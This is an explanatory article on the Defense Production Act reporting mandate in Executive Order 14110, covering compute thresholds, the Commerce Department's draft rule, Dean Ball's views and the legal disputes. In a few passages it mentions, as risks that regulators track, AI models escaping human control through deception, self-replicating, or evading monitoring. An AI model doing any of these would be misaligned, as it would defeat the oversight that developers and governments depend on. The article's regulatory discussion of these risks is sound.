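# Dean W. Ball and the Defense Production Act reporting mandate in Executive Order 14110

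## What the order required and which developers it reached

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive on artificial intelligence, on October 30, 2023. Most of it directed federal agencies to write guidelines, plans and reports, but Section 4.2 required private companies developing very large AI models to tell the Commerce Department what they were training, how they protected it and what their safety tests had found. Biden based that requirement on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but debate continued over what AI developers should have to disclose. Dean W. Ball, a policy writer who started the newsletter Hyperdimensional in January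 2024, has written about the issue.

Congress passed the DPA in the first months of the Korean War and has renewed it many times since. Title I lets the government require a company to accept a defense contract and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. Title VII contains the general provisions, including section 705, which lets the president require reports and records from companies. The reporting mandate used only section 705, so it did not require any company to sell the government anything or change what it made. Whether section 705 covers AI safety tests is legally disputed.

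### What companies had to report

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) put the reporting duty on two groups. The first was companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), learns from broad data, works across a wide range of contexts, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model also counted if someone could easily modify it to perform well at such tasks. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. Built-in safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition.

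These companies had to report to the government on an ongoing basis. They had to describe any current or planned training and the physical and digital measures protecting it. They also had to report who owned and who held the model weights, the learned parameters that anyone with a copy can use to run the model elsewhere. Finally, they had to share the results of red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it do harmful or unintended things, and explain what they had done in response.

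The red-team tests were supposed to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, which had not yet written any. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had already run relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software tools to influence real or virtual events, or self-replication. Section 4.2(a) did not require companies to run tests they had not planned or allow Commerce to hold back a release.

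The second group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large-scale computing cluster, whether or not they trained models themselves. This could be a company, a university or, in principle, a private individual. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power.

Later paragraphs of section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to draft rules making cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models. Biden based these provisions on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so the dispute over the DPA does not involve them.

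### Where the lines fell

A definition based on dangerous abilities is hard to apply because nobody can be sure what a model will do until it exists. Biden therefore told Commerce to set and regularly update the technical conditions that determined which models and clusters had to be reported. Until Commerce did so, the order's own numerical thresholds applied.

The reporting threshold for general models was 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training, a total known as training compute. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A computing cluster was reportable if it was housed in a single data center, was connected by networking of more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

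Numbers of this size mean little without an example. A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from counting: for each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations as the training procedure works backwards to correct the error. Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the published size of Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the largest openly available models of 2024:

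6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is 38% of the threshold, so that training run would not have required Meta to report. Reaching the threshold would have taken about 1.07 trillion parameters with the same data, or about 41 trillion tokens with the same number of parameters. The biological threshold was much easier to reach. A model with 10 billion parameters reaches it after about 1.7 trillion tokens.

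Nvidia rates its H100, the standard training chip at the time of the order, at roughly 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the reporting threshold. The newer B200 is rated a little over twice as fast, so about 44,000 would be enough. The order did not specify which precision to use, and both figures halve if the count uses 8-bit arithmetic, which some developers now train with. The cluster and training thresholds are fairly consistent with each other. A cluster exactly at the cluster threshold, running at 40% of its theoretical speed, would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations.

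### From one survey to a quarterly schedule

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information from developers. The department assigned this to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls and surveys the industries that the military depends on. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models.

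The order required information on an ongoing basis, so a single survey could not satisfy it. In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent regulation, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). BIS named section 705 of the DPA as its authority, whereas Biden's order had cited the act as a whole.

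The proposed rule had two stages. On April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, a company would email BIS to say whether it was conducting a training run or acquiring a cluster above the relevant threshold, or planned to within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and 7 days to respond to requests for clarification. A company that stopped doing anything reportable would still have to confirm that for seven more quarters.

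BIS kept the threshold for general models at 10^26 and moved biological models to a separate survey. It raised the networking speed in the cluster definition from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude some slower installations, but it dropped the condition that the machines sit in a single data center. Sites linked by fast enough connections could therefore count as one cluster. BIS also told companies to leave out "sparsity", a hardware shortcut that skips zeros and inflates a chip's advertised speed.

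Under the draft, BIS's questions "must address, but may not be limited to" training activities, weights, red-team results, and other information on the safety and reliability of these models or on activities or risks that raise national security concerns. In the explanatory part of the Federal Register notice, BIS presents this last category as a requirement of section 4.2(a)(i) of the order, but the order's list ends with red-teaming. BIS was adding a catch-all, and a company reading the draft could not have known how far the questions might go.

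The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the reporting requirement mostly in terms of military supply. It argued that makers of aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software were already using AI models, so the government needed to know how many American companies could build the most capable ones, how reliable and secure those models were, and what an adversary might do with them. In its public announcement, the bureau put more weight on safety, calling the information vital to ensuring that the technology could withstand cyberattacks and had limited risk of misuse. Companies' answers would stay confidential under the DPA.

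BIS estimated that the mandate would apply to between zero and 15 companies, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and acknowledged that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. On these figures the mandate was narrow and required fairly little work, at least if the questions stayed close to the listed topics.

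Some readers thought the draft rule required too little. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes broader quarterly reports that would give a truer picture of red-teaming, a confidential channel for employees at the covered companies, and a registry to track large collections of chips.

### Training compute as a first filter

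An advantage of counting operations is that a developer can estimate the total before training, because it has to book the chips. A compute threshold therefore suits a rule about activities six months ahead, when there is no model to test. It also spares small firms without a written exemption, since they cannot afford to reach it. And applying it takes little judgment, whereas officials and companies could argue for months over whether a model "could be easily modified" to help with a cyberattack.

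Compute is not a measure of danger, since a very large model may be harmless while a smaller one is dangerous. The order partly reflected this by setting the biological threshold a thousand times lower. A bigger problem is that the relation between compute and ability keeps shifting. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements in pretraining methods used in just two model families, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and described their combined effect across the field as a "massive reduction" in the compute needed for a given level of capability. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that pace, an ability that requires 10^26 operations one year requires about 1.7 × 10^25 the next and under 3 × 10^24 the year after, so a fixed threshold would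 soon be far too high to cover the models it was meant for.

The order allowed the threshold to be revised, but BIS seems to have expected to raise it. Its notice predicted that more companies would cross the threshold as the technology advanced, and suggested that future updates "may limit the number of additional impacted entities". Raising the threshold makes sense if the worry is paperwork, but faster algorithms are a reason to lower it if the worry is capability.

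Three years after the order, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, the order's reporting threshold. These included some models that advanced the frontier. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan's explanation is that rapid algorithmic progress has made training compute a poor indicator of what a model can do.

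The figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, and which now accounts for much of what models can do. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification on this point by Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder. BIS also expressly included reinforcement learning when it defined training in 2024, so under its rule most of Anthropic's 2026 releases would have fallen below the reporting threshold.

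Anthropic itself would probably still have had to report. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations. That is an outsider's guess, but a single training run above the threshold would have made the company subject to reporting. The proposed rule's questions concern dual-use foundation models, which are defined without a compute threshold. On that reading, one reportable run would have let BIS ask about the company's smaller models too. But the notice also says BIS intended the requirements for models that meet its technical conditions. A final rule would have had to settle which reading applied.

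The company-level trigger may also soon stop reaching leading developers. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan expects a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26, even with no limit on the pace of its own research. If he is right, a leading laboratory could comply fully with the 2024 draft and never report a training run.

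The duty to report computing clusters would have caught some of what the model threshold missed. Kaplan still thinks compute is perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories use so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Frontier developers therefore still need enormous clusters even when each training run is modest. But a cluster report gives a location and a capacity, and nothing about red-teaming or the security of model weights. If a developer rents its machines, the duty would seem to fall on the firm that possesses them.

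Kaplan would rather track together a model's abilities after all its training, its capacity to evade monitoring, and how much of AI research the models are doing themselves. He was writing about how laboratories should pace their own development, but the measures would also suit a regulator who wanted to know which models were dangerous. However, they are slower to apply and easier to dispute than a count of operations, and nearly all of them require a trained model. The mandate covered developers' plans, and there is still no obvious substitute for compute in assessing those.

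The threshold can change. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act still use 10^26, but 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for 10^25 instead. The 405-billion-parameter model in the example above falls well below the threshold in Biden's order but is at almost four times the lower one. A lower threshold would also cover more companies than the 15 at most that BIS expected, and if efficiency improved sixfold each year, it would need lowering again in little more than a year.

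## What Dean Ball has said about the mandate and about disclosure by AI developers

Ball has criticised compute thresholds since 2024, but he wanted to keep the reporting mandate. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, and after the November 2024 election Ball recommended a new order that would preserve its reporting requirements. He does not appear to have said publicly whether the DPA authorised them.

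Ball spent the first decade of his career at think tanks and other nonprofits. In the first post on Hyperdimensional, in January 2024, he said he was working on state and local policy at Stanford's Hoover Institution and called his outlook classical liberal and "un-apologetically pro-progress". By July 2024 he was a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, the title he was given on the podcast *David Rubenstein, Dean Ball, and Alan Rozenshtein on AI Federalism* (Ball, Frazier and colleagues, 2024). He then spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that interviewed him. He had left by mid-August 2025, when he discussed the job in Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball's *Navigating AI Policy* (2025). He became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation,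 another think tank. In 2026 he announced on The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he would build a policy team at the company. His 2024 comments on the mandate and his 2025 paper on thresholds predate that job.

### A replacement for Biden's order

In *Here's What I Think We Should Do*, a policy agenda published on Hyperdimensional in late 2024, Ball called the reporting requirements for frontier labs, biological models and large data centers "among the most important" of the order's provisions. He recommended replacing the order, if Trump repealed it, with a new one that "substantively preserves these requirements" and has a compute threshold that rises over time.

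Ball wanted to undo much of the rest of Biden's AI policy. In the same agenda, he called for retracting the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, withdrawing from a Council of Europe treaty on AI and relaxing the rules for federal agencies' use of AI. He also wanted to rewrite the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which he described as "comically overbroad". He complained that the administration had stretched "AI safety" to cover every conceivable harm. The reporting mandate covered only a handful of companies and a few severe dangers, which may be why he did not seek to undo it.

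The reporting mandate also fit Ball's view of what government could usefully do. He thought nobody yet knew enough about catastrophic risks from AI to justify top-down controls on models, and that government should first make the leading developers more transparent. A reporting requirement gives the government information without restricting what a company may build.

### Legal authority and the role of Congress

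Ball does not discuss in the agenda whether section 705 covers AI safety tests. He names the DPA once, when he recommends using Title III, which funds the expansion of industrial capacity, to invest in machine tools and foundries. That is a conventional use of the act, unrelated to its information-gathering power. In a February 2024 Hyperdimensional post, *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, he traced a threshold in a California bill to Biden's order but did not question the president's authority to set it. He also cautioned in the post that he was not a lawyer.

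A replacement order would also have needed a legal basis, and the DPA was the obvious candidate. Ball may have thought the act was sufficient when he made his recommendation, or he may not have considered the question.

Ball's employer, Mercatus, published a legal objection that should not be attributed to him. In the policy brief *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), Ashley Mehra, writing alone, argued that Biden had stretched the DPA beyond its purpose. Mercatus states on the brief that the views in it are not the center's official position. Mehra and Ball also differ on policy, since Mehra objected to using the act for disclosure requirements that Ball wanted a new order to preserve.

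Ball did not argue that Biden should have left the matter to Congress. In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) called for federal rather than state regulation of AI models, but they were objecting to state legislation. Ball also asked the next president to reimpose the reporting duties, which he is unlikely to have done if he believed that only Congress could impose them.

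### The fight over SB 1047

Ball directed his sharpest criticism in 2024 at California's SB 1047, which used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Biden's order but required far more of developers. Under the version introduced in February, a developer had to either accept a long list of restrictions or certify, before training, that it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility of a hazardous capability, such as helping someone cause $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

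Ball argued that no developer could honestly give that assurance. To illustrate this, he had GPT-4 write a phishing email. His prompt, in broken English, claimed to be from the IT director of a wastewater plant who needed employees to reset their passwords. GPT-4 could not have detected that the request was malicious, and the harm would have depended on how well the plant was protected. He pointed out that Apple could not guarantee that nobody would commit a crime with a MacBook either. He described the bill's scenarios of models breaking the law on their own as "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law" in an April email published on Marginal Revolution as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024).

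Developers had to certify under penalty of perjury, and Ball overstated the risk when he wrote that anyone who turned out to be wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony. Perjury in California requires a statement the person knows to be false, so an honest mistake would not have qualified. His main point still holds, because a careful company would hesitate to sign the certification.

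Biden's mandate did not require anyone to certify a model. A company could comply by reporting its test results in full, even if they were alarming. Opposing SB 1047 is therefore consistent with wanting to keep the mandate.

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the bill in September 2024. By then legislators had replaced the certificate with a duty to take "reasonable care" against critical harms. Ball explained his remaining objections on a Lawfare podcast, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024). He said nobody knew what reasonable care meant for models that were changing so quickly, or at what point a model had "materially enabled" a harm. He also could not see how a developer could comply while releasing the weights of much more capable models for anyone to download and modify.

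But he thought parts of SB 1047 were worth keeping, including published safety plans, audits of those plans and whistleblower protections. He preferred a federal law but would have accepted these measures from a state. He reasoned that the argument over the bill had depended on how capable AI would soon become, and that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta knew much more about that than he did. Disclosure could narrow that gap in knowledge, as long as it did not expropriate the companies' intellectual property or harm national security.

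Ball did not extend this to companies that only use AI. On the same podcast he criticised a California requirement that firms bidding for state contracts list their relevant uses of generative AI. He compared it to asking a bidder for every way it used computers, and thought some firms might do the work on paper to avoid the form.

### From large models to large companies

Ball's view of compute thresholds changed during 2024. In February he did not object to the threshold of 10^26 operations itself, and noted that even GPT-4 might fall below it. He objected that SB 1047 also covered any model with similar performance, however little computing power its developer had used. Small open-source teams were matching GPT-3.5 with a fraction of its parameters, sometimes every week. The bill would have covered these teams as they caught up with newer models, whereas a threshold based only on compute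 would not have.

Then, in September, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Giving o1 more time to reason improved its answers without making the model larger. This meant using more computing power when the model answered, which a threshold based on training compute does not count. Ball said on the October podcast that the o1 models scored highest on benchmarks yet did not appear to reach SB 1047's threshold, and that the small version, o1-mini, was far below it.

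This is hard to reconcile with his advice a few weeks later to raise the mandate's threshold over time. He gave no reason for that advice. A higher threshold would help if cheaper computing brought ordinary firms under the rule, but it would still miss a model like o1-mini, as the existing threshold did.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (July 2025), which Ball wrote with Ketan Ramakrishnan before joining the White House, sets out the full case against such thresholds. Its main example is SB 1047, but most of its reasoning applies equally to the threshold in Biden's order.

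One of their arguments is that training compute is becoming harder to count. When governments first proposed thresholds, people usually assumed that about 99% of it went into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. By 2025, industry observers estimated that later stages used 10 to 20% of the total. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and later training makes up 1% of the total, the total is about 9.1 × 10^25, below the threshold. If later training makes up 20%, the total is about 1.13 × 10^26 and the developer must report. A rule therefore has to specify which stages count, as BIS did when it included reinforcement learning.

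Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether the total should include the computing power used to generate synthetic training data, or work repeated after a run fails and restarts. A model might keep learning after its release, so ordinary use could count as training. A developer might also use a large, regulated model to discover a better design, then use that design to train a small model that falls below the threshold. They think these questions can be answered, but lawmakers would have to answer each one precisely while the technology kept changing. Companies would have reason to stay just under the threshold and regulators to audit them, which would burden both with little gain in safety.

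The two authors also expected the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed any threshold set in 2025, which would make thresholds less likely to miss them. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations suggests that they overestimated how reliably thresholds would catch such models.

They proposed instead regulating companies based on, for example, their annual spending on AI research or computing. They estimated that five to ten American firms were working at the frontier. Under this approach, a regulator could ask about a developer's activities as a whole, including how it protects secret algorithms and guards against sabotage by its own staff. The BIS draft might have come close to this in practice, but only for companies with at least one reportable training run.

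A spending test would miss a small developer with a dangerous model, and Ball's remarks about open-source teams show how quickly small developers can catch up. This omission would matter more for a rule meant to prevent misuse than for the kind Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted. Their main aim was to help the public and the government learn about risks early, and new abilities have tended to appear first at the companies that spend the most.

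### Public documents and a testing institute

Ball's late-2024 agenda already included regulating companies. Besides the replacement order, he proposed a law that would make frontier AI companies publish a responsible scaling policy, which explains how a developer will manage risks as its models improve, and a model specification, which describes how the developer wants its models to behave. Companies would not need government approval for either document unless a need for that emerged, but they would have to keep the promises in them. Employees who suspected a violation could report it to the federal government with legal protection against retaliation. Ball had not decided which agency should receive the reports.

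When a reader asked to whom all this would be transparent, Ball replied in the comments on Hyperdimensional, "To the public". He also confirmed that the rules would not apply to the government's own AI projects. Under the mandate, companies reported to BIS in confidence, so they could include details that would be unsafe to publish. Ball's two proposals would have complemented each other, since the public would have seen a developer's promises and the government some of the developer's findings.

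The weakness of the publication law is that it gives companies a reason to promise little, because they are bound by what they promise. The final version of SB 1047 partly addressed this by judging a developer's care against its peers' safety plans. Ball had praised that feature for making the legal standard clearer, but his own proposal included nothing like it. Enforcing his proposal would also have depended on employees noticing violations and being willing to report them.

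For testing, Ball wanted to keep the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created within NIST, but limit its work. It would work with the companies to develop evaluations of major risks, help other agencies test models using classified data, and write voluntary standards for scaling policies and for the security of model weights. It would also help private evaluators get started. He opposed giving it regulatory powers or moving it to the Department of Energy, where he feared it would focus too much on nuclear weapons.

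### Positions since 2025

In 2025, California took up SB 53, a narrower bill that required large developers to publish safety frameworks and protected whistleblowers. Ball had wanted to save these measures from SB 1047. In Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, he gave SB 53 roughly 75% odds of becoming law by the end of September, which was a forecast and not an endorsement. Newsom signed the bill on September 29.

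Ball still wanted Congress to override state AI laws. In an August 2025 post excerpted by the Foundation for American Innovation, he noted that state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year and predicted that more would follow until a federal framework replaced them. SB 53 was close in content to his own proposal, but it came from a state, the level of government he least wanted to act.

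He has remained sceptical that AI threatens human survival. Answering a question from Congressman Beyer in the comments on Hyperdimensional in 2026, he cited progress in making models behave as intended and the practical limits on what any one system can know. But he found it plausible that an AI could design a biological weapon capable of wiping out humanity. In 2024, he had wanted developers to keep reporting biological models, among other systems.

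The same year, he wrote a New York Times article with Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's AI adviser. According to The Week's *AI*, they argued that AI safety should not be a partisan issue and that Congress could act on it immediately.

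## Whether the Defense Production Act authorised the mandate

Ball wanted the reporting duties to continue but did not discuss which law could support them. Other writers did, and they disagree mostly about the scope of section 705 of the DPA.

### The wording of section 705

Section 705 of the DPA (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) lets the president obtain information and require reports from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" for enforcing or administering the act, or the rules and orders issued under it. The president therefore has wide discretion, but only to collect information that helps him carry out the act.

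In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that this power covers "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support national defense. The government could therefore defend the mandate as an industry study or under the more general power to require reports.

Either way, much depends on what "national defense" means. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a client alert on Biden's order, quotes the act's definition, which includes "programs for military and energy production or construction" and "homeland security, stockpiling, space, and any directly related activity". The definition also covers emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, meaning physical or computer systems so vital that losing them would badly damage national security, the economy or public health. Morrison Foerster did not say whether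 the mandate fit this definition.

Section 705 also requires the president to issue regulations ensuring that, before starting an inquiry, officials define its scope and purpose and confirm that no federal agency already has adequate data. Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for a large AI developer, but the government could also ask a court to order compliance.

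### Using the act in peacetime

Critics in Congress objected that the DPA was an emergency law and that there was no emergency. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, chaired a hearing on the order on March 21, 2024 (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024). She said the country was not at war, and that if AI was an emergency it was not a temporary one, so the new powers had "no logical sunset". Neil Chilson, a witness and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, argued in his written testimony, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that the order never identified an emergency and that its "ongoing" duties implied the administration did not expect any emergency to end. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, made a similar objection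 to the BIS draft that October.

The text of the act does not support this objection. Section 705 does not mention an emergency, whereas the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis for the order's rules on cloud providers, requires the president to declare one. Under the statement of policy in the *Defense Production Act*, agencies that buy for national defense should "continuously assess" industry's ability to meet production needs "under both peacetime and emergency conditions".

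President George H.W. Bush raised a similar objection when he signed a renewal of the act in 1992, saying that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans". Charlie Bullock quotes the remark in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024), the fullest legal defence of the mandate, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. In 2003, Congress expressly authorised industry studies and did not restrict them to emergencies. Critics could fairly ask Congress to change the law, but a court would have had to apply it as it stood.

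Neither a pending bill nor inaction by Congress changes what powers the president has. Chilson also argued, mistakenly, that the president could not regulate AI while Congress was considering dozens of bills on it. The mandate's defenders at the hearing made the opposite mistake. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat, said the president had to act because Congress had not, and Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said much the same about the use of the DPA.

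### The link to production

Chilson had a stronger argument about what the information was for. He wrote that the DPA deals with one kind of risk, that American industry might be unable to supply what national defense and disaster recovery require. Officials typically use section 705 to find out where to spend Title III money to expand capacity. But the United States already led the world in AI, and new duties for the largest models would, if anything, discourage companies from building them. He added that the mandate would mainly produce "reams of filings".

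Mehra developed this into an argument about the statute. She accepts that the wording of section 705 gives the president a lot of discretion, but he must use it to carry out the DPA, whose purpose she takes to be securing critical goods and services. To her, the reports looked more like preparation for regulating AI. She would require a clear "nexus" between a president's order and the purposes of the statute behind it, a test she takes from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 federal appeals court decision about a different law. The court struck down President Clinton's order because it conflicted with labor law, so its discussion of a nexus did not decide the case, though it is useful guidance for other courts.

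The government had a good answer to part of this. Bullock explains that BIS wanted the reports partly to learn whether it needed to encourage the development of these models, which is a normal subject for an industry study. Chilson may have been right that there was no shortage, but the government does not have to prove a shortage before checking for one.

Bullock also notes that presidents have used the DPA for purposes other than military production, such as supplying California with natural gas during its energy crisis of 2000–2001 and blocking Chinese investment in American semiconductor companies. The second example is weak support for the mandate, because Congress gave the president a separate, explicit power to block foreign takeovers.

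The argument differs for each kind of information the mandate covers. Training plans and computing clusters are plainly part of industrial capacity. The security of model weights is closely related, since a supplier is worse if an adversary can steal its product. Some red-team results are relevant too. If the armed forces are going to use a model, its resistance to cyberattack matters just as an engine's failure rate does.

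Asking whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen is harder to justify, because the answer reveals little about industry's ability to equip an army. When it announced the draft rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security called a limited risk of misuse "imperative for maintaining national defense", but did not connect this to production. The government would have done better to rely on the broader parts of the definition, such as emergency preparedness, which includes preparing for hazards to civilians. By Mehra's own account, those hazards include terrorism. Biden's order also defined the models it covered in wording close to the DPA's definition of critical infrastructure.

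Even then, the information would have to help the president carry out the DPA. He could, for example, use test results to decide whether to put orders for vaccines or protective equipment ahead of other customers' orders. This connection is real but indirect, and a president could make a similar argument about almost any dangerous technology. Chilson warned at the hearing that the order had "no limiting principle".

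Mehra thinks courts would probably uphold an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. She would also let the president make developers evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses such as cyberattacks, which goes further than Biden's mandate to report tests. Much of her criticism concerns aims stated in the order's general opening sections, such as preventing fraud, discrimination and job losses, while section 4.2 was about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A differently worded order might have met many of her objections while asking companies for much of the same information.

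### Recurring reports

Bullock acknowledges that the government has mostly used section 705 for one-off studies. For one typical study, *Defense Supply Chain Network* (2011), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) surveyed the Defense Department's suppliers sector by sector. BIS had also assessed the AI industry once, in 1994. The 2024 draft would instead have required reports indefinitely, with questions BIS could change as the technology developed.

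Section 705 is worded broadly enough to authorise the mandate's continuing reports. It lets the president require reports by regulation, and regulations usually impose continuing duties. Under the sentence added in 2003, the power "includes" industry studies, so it is not limited to them. A court might have doubted that permanent reporting is a "study", but the government could then have relied on the general power.

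Businesses that commented on the draft wanted fewer reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told BIS that it had not justified quarterly reporting and recommended annual reports. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year and more time to answer questions, according to Bullock. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security.

OpenAI's request pointed to a legal weakness in the draft's catch-all for unlisted topics. Section 705 requires BIS to define the scope of its questions, and a company could have argued that BIS had not done so for questions it had not yet identified. BIS might have fixed this by stating the scope and purpose of each questionnaire before sending it.

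The condition about existing data would have been easier to meet. Leading developers were already sharing some safety information voluntarily, but they chose what to share and when, so the government could reasonably say that this information was not adequate.

### The telecommunications survey

The best precedent for the mandate is a survey that the Commerce Department sent to telecommunications companies in April 2011. The Washington Examiner's *Obama invokes Cold-War law to unmask Chinese telecom spyware* reports that the department demanded details from companies including AT&T and Verizon about foreign-made hardware and software on their networks, and about security incidents such as the discovery of "unauthorized electronic hardware". According to TechSpot's *China could be leveraging electronic exports to spy on the US*, the survey went to dozens of companies under the DPA, and officials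 planned to share the results with the Defense Department and map who had made which parts.

StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2011) reported that many companies refused to answer at first because they feared that hackers would steal their answers from poorly protected government networks. The government then used its legal powers to compel them to answer. Mace raised the same fear about the AI mandate 13 years later, when she mentioned that hackers had broken into the commerce secretary's email.

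Discourse Magazine's *A New Executive Order Establishes Some Guideposts for AI Strategy* (2023) cited the survey within days of Biden's order as evidence that the mandate was neither unprecedented nor an abuse of power. It misdated the survey to 2012, but the error does not affect the argument. The magazine belonged to Mercatus, but the emailed article names no author, and nothing supports crediting it to Ball, who joined the center the following year.

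Two witnesses at the March 2024 hearing seem not to have known about the survey. Representative Tim Burchett asked whether the government had ever used the DPA to extract information from companies rather than to encourage production. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another think tank, answered, "Not that I am aware of." Chilson said he knew of no earlier case either, although his written testimony described section 705 as a common basis for industry assessments.

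The survey resembles the AI mandate in that Commerce forced private companies to disclose security problems and was more concerned with espionage than output. But it was a single survey about equipment already in use on networks that clearly counted as critical infrastructure. AI developers would have had to report repeatedly, and partly on what other people might do with their products. The precedent supports asking security questions under the DPA, but it does little to show that the government can keep asking them indefinitely.

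Discourse also argued that Congress had approved this kind of use by renewing the act twice after the survey. Editions of the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2014) confirm renewals in 2014 and 2018. Courts sometimes infer that Congress has accepted a settled reading of a law when it renews that law, but one survey that no court had reviewed is weak evidence of a settled reading. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument for President Trump's tariffs under IEEPA. The government had relied on an appeals court decision that upheld tariffs under an earlier statute, but six justices held that this single decision had not settled the meaning of the words Congress later reused.

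### The major questions doctrine

Mehra also thought the mandate might fail under the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive branch to have clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court set out this rule in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022. Mehra suggested that complying with the mandate could be expensive and delay new products, and that the hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures showed the subject's political importance.

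The economic argument for applying the major questions doctrine is weak. BIS expected the draft rule to take 5,000 hours a year, which even at $200 an hour would cost the companies a combined $1 million annually. Commerce also had no power to delay a model's release. The Supreme Court had previously applied the doctrine to the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt and to a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people.

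The argument from political significance is better. If the president could demand safety data from any industry whose products might threaten the public, he would have a very large power, even if he had so far used it on only a few companies. A court worried about that power could have required clearer authorisation from Congress.

Both sides could have cited *Learning Resources* in support. Chief Justice Roberts and two other justices wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes, and they treated the absence of any earlier IEEPA tariffs as a sign that the law did not allow them. Critics of the mandate could make a similar argument about permanent AI reports. But the tariffs also failed because IEEPA does not mention tariffs or duties, whereas section 705 expressly mentions requiring reports. The two sides disagree about which subjects those reports may cover.

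Mehra had expected courts to be more lenient when a president was responding to foreign threats. Roberts's group rejected that exception for tariffs but did not rule it out for other powers, and the three dissenting justices supported it. The other three justices ruled against the tariffs without using the major questions doctrine.

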